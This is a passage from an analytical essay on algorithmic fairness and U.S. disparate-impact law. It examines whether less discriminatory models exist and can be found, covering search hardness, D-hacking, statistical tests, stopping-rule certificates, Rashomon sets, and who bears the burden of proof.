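A firm may object that no fairer model could exist. The threshold $U^*$ that Laufer and colleagues derive for a zero gap is part of a fuller description of what any rule can achieve in a fixed population. A rule's gap and its usefulness, $U = \mathrm{TPR} - \lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}$, depend only on the shares it selects of four kinds of people. Write $a_g$ for the share of qualified members of group $g$ that it selects and $b_g$ for the share of unqualified members. Then

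$$d = BR_1 a_1 + (1-BR_1)\,b_1 - BR_2 a_2 - (1-BR_2)\,b_2$$

$$U = \frac{n_1 BR_1 a_1 + n_2 BR_2 a_2}{n_+} - \lambda\,\frac{n_1(1-BR_1)\,b_1 + n_2(1-BR_2)\,b_2}{n_-}$$

If rules can select people at random, each share can take any value from 0 to 1, and the possible pairs of $d$ and $U$ fill a polygon. The perfect rule, which selects exactly the qualified people, is at the polygon's highest point.

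Suppose 90 of the 150 applicants in the first group are qualified, and 10 of the 50 in the second. The perfect rule then has a gap of 40 points. Rejecting a qualified member of the first group narrows the gap by two thirds of a point, while accepting an unqualified member of the second narrows it by 2 points, because the second group is smaller. With $\lambda = 1$, each error of either kind reduces usefulness by 0.01. Accepting 20 unqualified members of the second group therefore closes the gap with the least loss of usefulness, leaving a usefulness of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90 percent. Closing it by rejections alone would take 60 errors.

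If the firm's model has a usefulness above the threshold, some gap is unavoidable. The smallest possible gap is

$$d_{\min} = (BR_1 - BR_2) - \frac{1-U}{\min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right]}$$

This formula follows from Laufer and colleagues' proof. The formula printed in their theorem gives a usefulness instead of a gap. In the example, a model with a usefulness of 0.9 must have a gap of at least 20 points.

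If wrong selections do the firm a lot of harm, this limit can matter even for a model that makes many mistakes. Suppose the firm's model selects 80 of the 100 qualified applicants and 10 of the 100 unqualified ones. With $\lambda = 1$, its usefulness is 0.7, and an equally useful rule with no gap exists. With $\lambda = 3$, its usefulness is 0.5 but the threshold falls to 0.4, so the smallest possible gap is 6.7 points. A firm that relies on the limit would have to show that wrong selections harm it that much.

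### Why the difficulty of the search is a weak excuse

A firm may also object that a fairer model exists but is too hard to find. Laufer and colleagues prove that this can be true even for a firm that knows every type of applicant, how common each type is in each group, and how likely its members are to be qualified. The firm only has to choose which types to select. But deciding whether some choice is at least as useful as the current model and has a smaller gap is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

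The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to find numbers that add up to zero in a list of positive and negative whole numbers. For each positive number $w$, the proof creates a type with $2w$ qualified members of the first group. For each negative number $w$, it creates a type with $2|w|$ qualified members of the second group. The current model selects only one extra person, who belongs to the first group. Unqualified applicants make the groups equal in size, but there are so many of them that selecting them would reduce the model's performance too much.

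Every type except the extra person contains an even number of selectable people. A rule can therefore get the difference between the groups below one person only by selecting equal numbers from both, and that selection solves the puzzle. For example, if the list is 3, 8, −5 and 2, selecting the types for 3, 2 and −5 gives 10 people from each group.

Laufer and colleagues call this hardness weak because a firm can quickly find a model that is almost the least discriminatory. If the law ignores trivial improvements, the firm needs nothing better. But they define "almost" as a proportion of the gap and leave out the proof, and a proportional guarantee cannot hold in general. In the construction above, the only possible improvement removes the whole gap, so a method that always found a 10 percent improvement when one existed would also solve the puzzle. An absolute margin, such as a tenth of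 a percentage point, avoids this problem because the firm can round each type's contribution to the gap and then search the rounded totals.

### Searching at random

Firms have samples instead of complete information, so Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search on real data. They split the Adult income data and the German credit data into training, evaluation and test sets. They trained 10,000 models of each kind, either on random resamples of the training data or, for random forests, with different random seeds. They then sampled up to 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap between men and women on the evaluation data, and measured it on the test data. They repeated the sampling 2,000 times.

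The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models drawn, in points on a 100-point scale. An asterisk marks a change that Laufer and colleagues report as statistically significant. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the test data.

| Data and search | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | Best on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, resampling | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
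| Adult, logistic regression, resampling | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest, resampling | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| German, decision tree, resampling | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1% |
| German, logistic regression, resampling | −1.4 | −0.6 | 2% |
| German, random forest, new seeds | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German, random forest, resampling | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1% |

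On the Adult data, the search reduced the gap for new people, and with random forests it did so without making the models less useful. On the much smaller German dataset, the search had no reliable benefit. Picking one of 100 models at random would find the best one 1 percent of the time, and using the evaluation data to choose found it hardly more often.

For random forests on the Adult data, the chance of picking the best model fell as more models were drawn. A larger draw includes more models with nearly equal gaps, and random differences between the two datasets can change their ranking. Some scholars have suggested penalising firms that considered and rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues object that a firm searching in good faith will often reject such a model.

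### D-hacking

A developer can also exploit chance differences between samples, deliberately or by accident, by choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this D-hacking and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until a result appears statistically significant.

They trained four kinds of classifier to have a small selection-rate gap between men and women. They used 2,754 Boston mortgage records, collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and the 1,000 German credit records. They randomly split each dataset ten times, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. The table shows the gap on the test data in percentage points, first as an average over the ten splits and then on the split where logistic regression did best.

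| Classifier | Boston, average | Boston, one split | German, average | German, one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression was the least fair classifier on average in both datasets, but a developer who reported only one split could present it as the fairest. In Boston, the apparent gap would be a third of the average. All these figures come from test data, so testing on held-out data does not prevent this if the developer can choose which split to report.

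The German results also show how little a small test set can reveal. If 200 people are split evenly between two groups and a model selects half of each, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 points. A model with no real gap would show an average gap of between 5 and 6 points in either direction. The averages for the four classifiers, which run from 8.1 to 9.2 points, are too close together to rank them.

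Models usually look even fairer on the data used to train them. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data and found a larger gap between men and women on new people than on the training data, especially when the training sample was small. Some techniques for making models fairer doubled the difference between these two gaps compared with ordinary training.

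A larger sample doesn't help if the new applicants come from a different population. Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them in a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The fairest model also changed, from the random forest in Suffolk County to the support vector machine in the new area.

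Courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and Black and colleagues argue that firms should meet a similar standard when they claim a model is fair. They recommend testing over several splits of the data, reporting confidence intervals, recording every analysis and registering the planned test in advance. Regulators could also test models on confidential data that developers have never seen. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) address the separate question of how long a firm must search, treating it as a problem of when to stop.

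### A test for whether an algorithm can be improved

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test that separates the search for an alternative from its evaluation. Write $A_g(h)$ for a model's accuracy in group $g$ and $d(h)$ for its disparity, by whatever measures suit the case. A candidate $h$ improves on the deployed model $h_0$ if

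$$A_1(h) > (1+\Delta_1)A_1(h_0), \quad A_2(h) > (1+\Delta_2)A_2(h_0), \quad |d(h)| < (1-\Delta_f)|d(h_0)|$$

The null hypothesis is that no model in the chosen class meets all three conditions. If every $\Delta$ is zero, an alternative must be fairer and strictly more accurate for both groups. A plaintiff who needs to show only similar accuracy could allow a small loss of accuracy by making $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ slightly negative.

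The analyst splits the data at random, for example in half, and uses one part to find a candidate by any method. The analyst then tests each of the three conditions on the other part. To estimate how much each result could vary by chance, the analyst uses the bootstrap, recalculating the result on many random resamples of the test data. The p-value for the split is the largest of the three tests' p-values, because the candidate has to pass every test.

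One split could give a low p-value by chance, so the analyst repeats the whole procedure several times and takes the median p-value. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis only if this median is below 2.5 percent, which keeps the chance of a false rejection to 5 percent. The stricter cut-off is necessary because the splits reuse the same people. If the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most a 2.5 percent chance of a p-value that low in large samples. The expected share of such splits is therefore at most 2.5 percent, so the probability that they make up half or more of all splits is at most 5 percent.

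Taking the median also makes cheating harder. An analyst who secretly ran 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false rejection. Under the median rule, a false rejection requires half the splits in a single run to be misleading. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median rule is more robust to this kind of manipulation if there are enough splits, and seven are enough at the 5 percent level if the p-values are independent. The rule doesn't prevent an analyst from trying many definitions of fairness and reporting only one.

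Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enroll the 3 percent of patients with the highest risk scores in extra care. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. They measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, and disparity by the difference in this number between Black and white patients. A higher number for Black patients means they had to be sicker to be enrolled.

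The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs, so Auerbach and colleagues trained random forests to predict illnesses instead. Over seven splits, the Black patients enrolled by the hospital's algorithm averaged 6.3–6.9 illnesses and the white patients 5.0–5.3. The random forests raised both averages above 7 and reduced the difference from 1.2–1.6 illnesses to 0.1–0.4. The median p-value was 0.0001. Further tests supported a 64 percent reduction in disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group.

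When accuracy was measured by health costs instead, the test no longer rejected the null hypothesis. The hospital's defence would therefore depend on whether its legitimate purpose was to find the sickest patients or the most expensive ones. The result also concerns differences in illness among enrolled patients, so it doesn't directly show a smaller gap in selection rates.

As with Liu and colleagues' test, failing to reject doesn't prove that the disparity was unavoidable. Here the analyst's search method may also be too weak to find an alternative that exists. A rejection shows that the search method can find better models, but it doesn't identify which one to adopt. Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the method once more on all the data to get a replacement, but that leaves no held-out data for testing the final model. The test needs outcomes for everyone, so Liu and colleagues'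 methods are better suited to data with missing outcomes.

### From a sample minimum to a claim about the population

The difference between testing one model and searching many also affects certificates computed on training samples. Most theoretical guarantees about new data cover prediction errors and not fairness, according to *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026), which derives guarantees for disparities as well. A simpler standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, is enough to show the scale of the problem. For a class of $M$ models fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's selection-rate gap $\hat d(h)$ in a random sample differs from its gap $d(h)$ in the population by at most

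$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4M/\delta)}{2n_1}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4M/\delta)}{2n_2}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people from each group in the sample. With 250 people in each group and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 19 points for one model and 34 points for 33,000 models, about as many as the rule lists in Mata and colleagues' study. With 25,000 people in each group, the margin for 33,000 models falls to 3.4 points. Real errors are usually smaller than these conservative margins, but the margins show why searching many models takes much more data than testing one.

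A plaintiff can avoid the larger margin by choosing one alternative and then testing it on new people. A defendant who claims that no fairer model exists can't do this, because the claim covers every model in the class. If the set of accurate models were fixed, the smallest gap in a sample would on average be smaller than the true smallest gap, because the search selects models that look fair by chance. This would favour the plaintiff. But the cap on errors also comes from the sample, so a fair model that is accurate enough in the population may make a few extra mistakes in the sample and be excluded, which favours the defendant.

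To extend a certificate to the population, the defendant should therefore loosen the cap to allow for chance errors in measuring accuracy, recompute the minimum, and subtract the margin for the gap. If the result is still above zero, the sample supports the claim that every sufficiently accurate model in the class has a disparity in the population. A certified minimum of 10 points in a sample of 500 people would fail this test even for a single model.

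## How much searching is enough: developers' certificates and plaintiffs' estimates

A developer may be able to show that it searched long enough for a fairer model, even if it can't prove that none exists. But another round of random retraining, as in Laufer and colleagues' experiments, might always produce a model with a smaller gap. A plaintiff, meanwhile, may not be able to afford to train a model comparable to the defendant's.

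### When another model is not worth training

Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule for the developer. It retrains at random, discards any model that isn't accurate enough for the business, and keeps the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on its test data. Each new model costs $c$, and reducing the gap by one unit is worth $b$. If $U_t$ is the gap of the best model after $t$ tries, the developer can stop once the expected gain from one more try is no larger than the cost divided by the benefit:

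$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_t - U_{t+1}\,] \le \gamma = \frac{c}{b}$$

Suppose a model costs $1,000 to train and reducing the disparity by one percentage point is worth $100,000. The threshold $\gamma$ is then 0.0001, or 0.01 points, which is the reduction worth $1,000. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 points, and one new model in 50 would have a gap of 9, training another model would reduce the gap by 0.02 points on average. That reduction is worth $2,000, so the developer should train another model.

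Hays and colleagues take as given both the training cost $c$ and the value $b$ of reducing disparity by one point. A developer can document its training costs, but no statute sets $b$, so a developer can stop searching early by choosing a low value for it.

The developer also doesn't know how many better models it has yet to find. Hays and colleagues therefore split the expected gain into the chance that the next model is better and the average improvement if it is. The improvement can't exceed the current gap $u$, because they count only gaps that disadvantage the protected group, so the best possible value is zero. For the chance of a better model, they prove an upper bound that holds for any training process whose runs are independent:

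$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}, \qquad t \ge 2$$

The bound works because a long run of failures would be unlikely if better models were common. If 10 percent of models were better than the current best, the chance of training 60 models without finding one would be 0.2 percent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of improvement stays below $\bar p_t$ throughout the search, so the developer can check the bound after every model and stop whenever $u\,\bar p_t$ falls below $\gamma$. This flexibility makes the bound looser. With 95 percent confidence, the bound after 60 models is 11.3 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if the developer had committed to exactly 60 models in advance.

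### What the certificate costs

The table applies the formula at 95 percent confidence to a search that costs $1,000 per model and whose best model has a gap of 10 points.

| Models trained | Bound on the chance of improvement | Bound on the expected gain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points | $10,000 |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points | $60,000 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points | $100,000 |
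| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points | $1 million |
| about 12,400 | 0.1% | 0.01 points | $12.4 million |

The developer needs about 12,400 models to reach the threshold of 0.01 points. But eliminating the whole 10-point gap is worth only $1 million, so the certificate costs 12 times the most the developer could gain from the search. Cheaper training doesn't reduce the total cost, because it also lowers the threshold, which raises the number of models needed roughly in proportion. For small thresholds, the total cost is about the value of eliminating the remaining gap multiplied by $\ln(t/\delta)$.

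A developer can lower the bound by assuming more about the models it has not yet trained. If, near the bottom of the distribution, models with smaller gaps are at least as rare as those with larger ones, the average improvement is at most half the current gap, and the bound halves. If the developer knows that no model in the class has a gap below some value $a$, perhaps from a solver's proof, the improvement is at most $u - a$. Hays and colleagues also tried to estimate the average improvement from the models already trained, but this made the bounds slightly worse because the estimate used up part of the 5 percent allowance for error.

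Hays and colleagues suggest also using their method in reverse, to infer from a developer's decision to stop searching how it weighed disparity against cost, and a court could do the same. For example, a developer that stops after 100 models with a gap of 10 points has a certified bound of 0.74 points per model. At $1,000 per model, stopping is justified only if reducing the disparity by a point is worth no more than about $1,355 to the developer. The court could then ask whether that value is reasonable.

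### The experiments on retraining

Hays and colleagues describe their datasets as related to credit and housing, although the models predict income, employment and whether an application led to a mortgage. The employment and mortgage datasets use records from Alabama and New York. For each dataset, they compared white people with everyone else. They treated the full dataset as the population, drew 3,000 records from it, and trained 5,000 models on random parts of those records. They repeated this 45 times for each dataset with logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

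The gap between groups often differed by about 20 points between the most and least disparate models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. Random forests on the mortgage data were an exception: the model with the smallest gap could be about 5 points less accurate, a loss many lenders would reject.

In every combination of dataset and method, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point per new model after about 60 models. In several, it was tiny after fewer than 10. This is good evidence that long searches of this kind soon bring little further improvement. But the experimenters could calculate the true gain only because they had all 5,000 models. A real developer has only the certified bound, which after 60 models is still 11 percent of the smallest gap found. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, where the average gap was 30 points, that is nearly 3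 points per model.

The results may also differ at a large lender. Hays and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $0.00004 to train. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, so their models cost more to train and probably vary less between training runs.

Another problem with the 95 percent guarantee is that, on a finite test set, the model with the smallest measured gap leads partly because of luck. Hays and colleagues assume that the part due to luck doesn't shrink as the search continues, so the real gain from another model is no larger than the measured one. In their experiments, the bound should have failed in at most 5 percent of searches. On the employment data, it failed in 16 to 38 percent of searches with ordinary models and in up to 48 percent with models trained to be fairer. On the mortgage data, it failed in no more than 5 percent. When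 they used each model's exact gap in the population, the bound almost never failed.

Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial set-up, which uses a finite pool of models in place of an unlimited supply. But the inequality in their stated assumption is the reverse of the one their proof needs, and they use this reversed inequality to check whether the assumption holds. The check therefore can't show that the guarantee would hold for a real developer.

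### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers one training process, which the developer must fix in advance and can't adjust in response to earlier results. The process can be broad: it could pick at random between random forests and neural networks, for example, or draw its settings from a list. But the certificate doesn't cover features, data or prediction targets outside that process.

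A developer's certificate can be correct even if the developer has considered only one model. Suppose the process has no randomness, so every run produces the same model with a gap of 10 points. After about 12,400 identical runs, the developer in the example could correctly certify that another run is not worth its cost.

Changing the training method can reduce disparities more than retraining with the same method. Hays and colleagues also trained models with Fairlearn, a software package that limits the selection-rate gap during training. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the average gap fell from 30.0 to 24.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 73.4 to 73.3 percent. Across ordinarily retrained models, the gap had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the average Fairlearn model had a smaller gap than almost any model that ordinary retraining was likely to produce.

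The choice of what to predict can matter even more. The hospital in Auerbach and colleagues' study could have retrained its cost model any number of times without ever testing a model that predicts illnesses instead. Hays and colleagues accept that their procedure is one part of a larger search, and suggest that a developer with a certificate should shift its effort to other parts of the process.

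### Why random search misses the fairest models

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measure how much a deliberate search adds. They start from the most accurate model possible with the available features, which predicts a positive outcome for anyone whose probability $p_i$ of one is above 50 percent. They describe every other model by the predictions it flips. Flipping the prediction for someone with a 60 percent probability raises the chance of an error from 40 to 60 percent, so it adds 0.2 expected errors. In general a flip adds $|2p_i - 1|$. With $\theta_i = 1$ for each flipped prediction and 0 otherwise, a model belongs to the Rashomon set if

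$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i\,|2p_i - 1| \le \varepsilon$$

This set is enormous because it doesn't restrict the model class. For the 1,000 people in the German credit data, Dai and colleagues calculate that it contains about $5 \times 10^{65}$ models at a tolerance of half a percentage point and $6 \times 10^{119}$ at 2 points.

Finding the fairest of them is still quick. To close a selection-rate gap, the computer rejects members of the favoured group the best model only just selected, accepts members of the other group it only just rejected, and tries different proportions of the two. This amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is hard in general, but it is easy here because the computer can flip each person's prediction separately.

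A small example shows why random sampling does so much worse. Suppose 1,000 applicants are split into two groups of 500, and the most accurate model selects 300 from the first group and 200 from the second, a gap of 20 percentage points in selection rates. In each group, 100 people are borderline. The model selects 50 of them, who each have a 55 percent chance of being qualified, and rejects the other 50, who each have a 45 percent chance. Only these 200 predictions can change. Each change adds 0.1 expected errors, so allowing accuracy to fall by 1 percentage point, or 10 expected errors, allows 100 changes.

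The fairest model rejects the 50 borderline applicants who had been selected in the first group and accepts the 50 who had been rejected in the second, which removes the gap. It is the only one of the more than $8 \times 10^{59}$ models in the set with a gap of zero. In a model drawn at random, flips that widen the gap are about as common as flips that narrow it, so they mostly cancel out. The average gap is still 20 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A developer who draws 40 models and keeps the fairest can expect a gap of about 17 points.

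Dai and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. They estimated the probabilities with logistic regression and compared the fairest model with 950 models drawn at random from the set. In the German data, deliberate optimisation eliminated the gap between men and women at a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points. Even at five times that tolerance, only about one random model in 40 reduced the gap by at least 46 percent. In a dataset of 184,308 health records, optimisation also eliminated the gap at a tolerance below half a point, while random sampling was not very effective. Random flips cancel out more completely in larger datasets. On the Adult income data, even the fairest model needed a tolerance of slightly more than 2 points to eliminate the gap.

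A random model from this set also tends to be about as inaccurate as the tolerance allows, because there are far more ways to make many flips than a few. The developer would lose accuracy and gain little fairness.

But ordinary retraining doesn't draw evenly from every possible pattern of flips. When Dai and colleagues sampled only logistic regression models, the models used on average 40 percent of the tolerance in the German data and 2 percent in the health data. In the health data, these models also reduced the gap more than unrestricted sampling did, probably because changing a linear model's weights moves the scores of many similar people in the same direction. Hays and colleagues also found a wide spread of gaps when they retrained models, for similar reasons. So a developer can sometimes reduce the gap meaningfully by retraining at random, but a certificate that retraining has stopped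 helping doesn't show that a deliberate search would fail too.

The two searches differ in how easy they are to defend in court. Dai and colleagues' fairest model uses group membership to decide who gets a positive prediction, which invites a claim of disparate treatment. A developer can instead use group data only during training and leave it out of the final model, but that search can't reach every model in the set. Dai and colleagues also calculate the loss of accuracy from estimated probabilities, and if the estimates are poor, the fairest model may make more errors than the tolerance allows. Their results changed little when they estimated the probabilities with a different method, and on the Adult data the optimised models also performed well on people outside the training sample.

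Optimisation also affects whose predictions change. In the German data, at the tolerance where the gap disappears, the fairest model changes the predictions for 11.6 percent of women and 3.3 percent of men. Random models change them for 6.2 percent of women and 5.1 percent of men. Dai and colleagues regard the optimised model's uneven effect as a second kind of inequality, because women would be more exposed to the arbitrary choice of a model. But every change the optimiser makes for women turns a negative prediction into a positive one, so a female applicant has little reason to object.

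### A plaintiff's estimate from small models

A deliberate search is of little use to a plaintiff who can't train a comparable model. The defendant may also refuse to share its model and training data because they are trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose estimating the frontier of accuracy and fairness from small models and extrapolating it to models of the defendant's size. If the contested model is far from the estimated frontier, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists, even though nobody has trained it.

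The plaintiff would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and two facts about the contested model: how many adjustable parameters it has and how many records the developer used to train it. The plaintiff trains a set of small models, each of which minimises its prediction loss plus a penalty on the gap between the groups' average scores. Changing the weight of the penalty gives models with different gaps. The lowest loss at each gap traces the frontier for small models, and the plaintiff fits a formula to it. Written with $d$ for the gap, $P$ for the number of parameters and $T$ for the number of training records, the formula simplifies to

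$$\text{loss}(d) = C_1 + \frac{C_2}{P^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{T^{C_4}} + C_5\left\{ C_6\left[-\ln(1-r) + \frac{r}{2(1-r)}\right] + (1-C_6)\left[-\ln r + \frac{1-r}{2r}\right] \right\}$$

where $r = C_7 - d$. The loss here is the logistic loss, calculated from scores. The terms with $P$ and $T$ come from earlier research on how losses fall as models and datasets grow. They raise or lower the whole frontier by the same amount, while the part in curly brackets determines its shape. Once the plaintiff has estimated the seven constants, inserting the contested model's $P$ and $T$ gives the frontier for a model of that size.

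Cen and colleagues derive the frontier's shape by finding the ideal model for an imaginary population with a different disparity. $C_7$ is the first group's average score, $r$ is the second group's, $C_5$ is the second group's share of the population, and $C_6$ is the share of the second group with a negative outcome. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 60 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second have a positive outcome. According to the formula, reducing the gap from 20 points to 10 raises the loss by 0.01, and reducing it from 10 points to zero raises the loss by a further 0.07. A contested model with a gap of 20 points and a loss just over 0.01 above the frontier could therefore have had half the gap with no more loss.

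The derivation strictly applies only if features are independent of group membership, which is rarely true. It also assumes that trained models fall short of the ideal by the same amount at every gap. Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features, making group membership depend on the features to see whether the formula still held. They trained networks of several sizes, with three runs at each of 100 penalty weights. A single set of constants gave curves close to the observed frontiers across sizes, and the loss fell with model size much as predicted.

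These tests are encouraging but limited. Cen and colleagues varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, so they didn't test whether the formula extrapolates to larger datasets. They call the fit good but imperfect and report that several sets of constants fit the same points. The fitted constants also don't always match what they are meant to represent. In one experiment the second group made up 20 percent of the population, but the fitted value of $C_5$ was 0.0176. A curve that fits small models for the wrong reasons may be badly wrong for a model thousands of times larger. Seven models are in principle enough to estimate seven constants, but there would be none left to check the fit.

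Cen and colleagues call their method conservative because a search with small models will miss some of the best ones and their theorem gives an upper bound on the frontier's loss. Both facts would make the contested model look closer to the frontier than it is. But an extrapolation can err in either direction, and the method has no confidence interval yet. Cen and colleagues also suggest that a plaintiff might choose a curve entirely below the observed points, which would favour the plaintiff. A court may therefore hesitate to treat the estimate as proof that an alternative exists. They suggest that the estimate could at least support a request for the data and access that the defendant has refused.

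### When places are limited

The methods described so far compare models by their scores or predictions. Jain and colleagues object that when places are scarce, different models may still lead to the same decisions. If a hospital can enroll 250 patients, it normally takes the 250 with the highest scores, so two models that score patients differently but have the same top 250 would enroll the same people.

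Jain and colleagues tested this on the hospital data mentioned earlier, in simulations with 1,000 patients each. A patient counted as qualified if they had at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers collected good models in four ways: changing the features, resampling the training data, reordering it, or slightly altering a trained network's weights. In one setting, 1,000 networks with altered weights produced only 26 different selections of patients, while 1,000 models trained on resampled data produced 1,000. Even with resampling, two selections chosen at random agreed on 95 percent of patients.

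Counting models can therefore exaggerate how many alternatives a developer has considered. The models can also miss most of the selections that would serve the hospital equally well. If 50 of 100 candidates are qualified and the hospital has 25 places, it can select 21 qualified people and 4 unqualified ones in about $2 \times 10^{19}$ ways. Some of these selections would be much fairer than any that the models produce.

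Auerbach and colleagues measured disparity as the difference in average illnesses between selected Black and white patients. Jain and colleagues used the ratio instead, so a value above 1 means Black patients are at a disadvantage. The table shows the lowest ratios they found. The column for ideal selections gives the ratio when the hospital selects as many qualified patients as the models do, picking the sickest first. The last column gives the ratio for a lottery that reserves three quarters of the places for the patients with the highest scores and draws the rest from the patients next in line.

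| Places | Qualified | Ideal selections | Four ways of sampling models | Lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 0.86 | 1.12 to 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 55% | 0.92 | 1.10 to 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 32% | 1.21 | 1.25 to 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.90 | 1.24 to 1.30 | 1.23 |

A defendant can reasonably reply that the ideal selections depend on knowing who will fall ill in the following year, which no hospital knows when it chooses patients. The hospital therefore could not have adopted the selection with a ratio of 0.86. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such selections may be hard to find with the information available, but argue that knowing they exist should push decision-makers to collect better data. All the good models gave Black patients lower predicted risks than equally sick white patients, which suggests that the features themselves are part of the problem.

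A plaintiff can reply that none of the four methods searched for fairer models. They sampled accurate models, much as the random draws in Dai and colleagues' study did, so the results show the limits of undirected sampling. A deliberate search that measured disparity among the patients selected might do better without knowledge of the future. The plaintiff could also propose the lottery, which needs only one model. It had a lower ratio than all four sampling methods in three of the four settings, and Jain and colleagues put the typical loss at about 1 percent of the places going to qualified patients.

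## Who must prove that a fairer model exists, and what counts as necessity

Sometimes neither side can show whether a fairer model exists. Suppose an employer's model has a gap of 8 points. A solver runs for a week without finding an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, but it proves only that no such model has a gap below 3 points, so one with a gap of 4 points may or may not exist. The judge still has to decide the case, and the side with the burden of proof loses.

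In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, who also led the D-hacking study, Koepke and colleagues propose moving part of this burden to the defendant. They argue that a company shouldn't be able to defend a model as necessary unless it first made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one. They limit the proposal to employment, housing and credit, and called it novel because no court had yet addressed the question.

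### Why the developer should search

Black and colleagues conclude from the large number of equally accurate models that a less discriminatory one almost always exists. A developer that compares models only by accuracy is unlikely to find it. But the developer already trains and tests many candidates, so it can compare their disparities with little extra work. A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the computing power to do this, and may not know that the model treats groups differently.

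This premise is weaker than it sounds. Black and colleagues illustrate it with a model that is wrong about one person out of ten. That person could be any of the ten, so they count ten possible models, but some of these may not correspond to any usable rule. They also accept that a search may not find a large reduction in disparity, especially if the current model is already accurate. Laufer and colleagues' random search of the German credit data, for example, had no reliable benefit for new people. The evidence for a duty to search is therefore stronger than the evidence for presuming that a search would have succeeded.

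Black and colleagues find legal support in the word "necessity". If a company could have met its goal equally well with a less harmful model, it didn't need the one it used. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer pleading business necessity must show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts had adopted this rule by 1974. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described today's third step, in which the plaintiff offers the alternative, but it didn't say whether *Lorillard* still applied.

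Some courts have continued to require employers to prove that no suitable alternative exists. In 1993, the Eighth Circuit appeals court considered a pizza company's ban on beards for delivery drivers, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The company had to prove that it had no effective alternative with less impact, and it lost because it could easily have made a medical exception. In 2006, the same court said that an employer must show that other measures could not produce the same results.

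Regulators have made similar statements. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines direct employers validating a test to investigate alternatives and make a reasonable effort to learn about them. In 2023, the EEOC warned that an employer may be liable if it considers a less discriminatory algorithm during development and fails to adopt it. Officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, called rigorous searches for alternatives a critical part of complying with fair lending law.

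The employment statements carry less weight than they did in 2024. The Office of Legal Counsel has rejected the legal basis of the guidelines. In its June 2026 opinion, the office also proposes changes to disparate impact liability under Title VII, according to Morenoff (2026), a critic of that liability.

### "Refuses to adopt"

The main objection to the proposal is based on the wording of Title VII. The U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps in *Ricci*, and only the last concerns alternatives. At that step, the plaintiff has to show that the employer refuses to adopt one. If employers already had to rule out alternatives to prove necessity, it is unclear why Congress would have written a separate provision that puts this burden on plaintiffs.

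Black and colleagues reply that the separate provision would still have a purpose, because a plaintiff might find an alternative that a reasonable search had missed. They also point to the statute's history. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification and that the plaintiff had to disprove it. Congress put the burden of proving necessity back on employers in 1991, but on alternatives it only told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, when the relationship between *Lorillard* and *Albemarle* was still unsettled.

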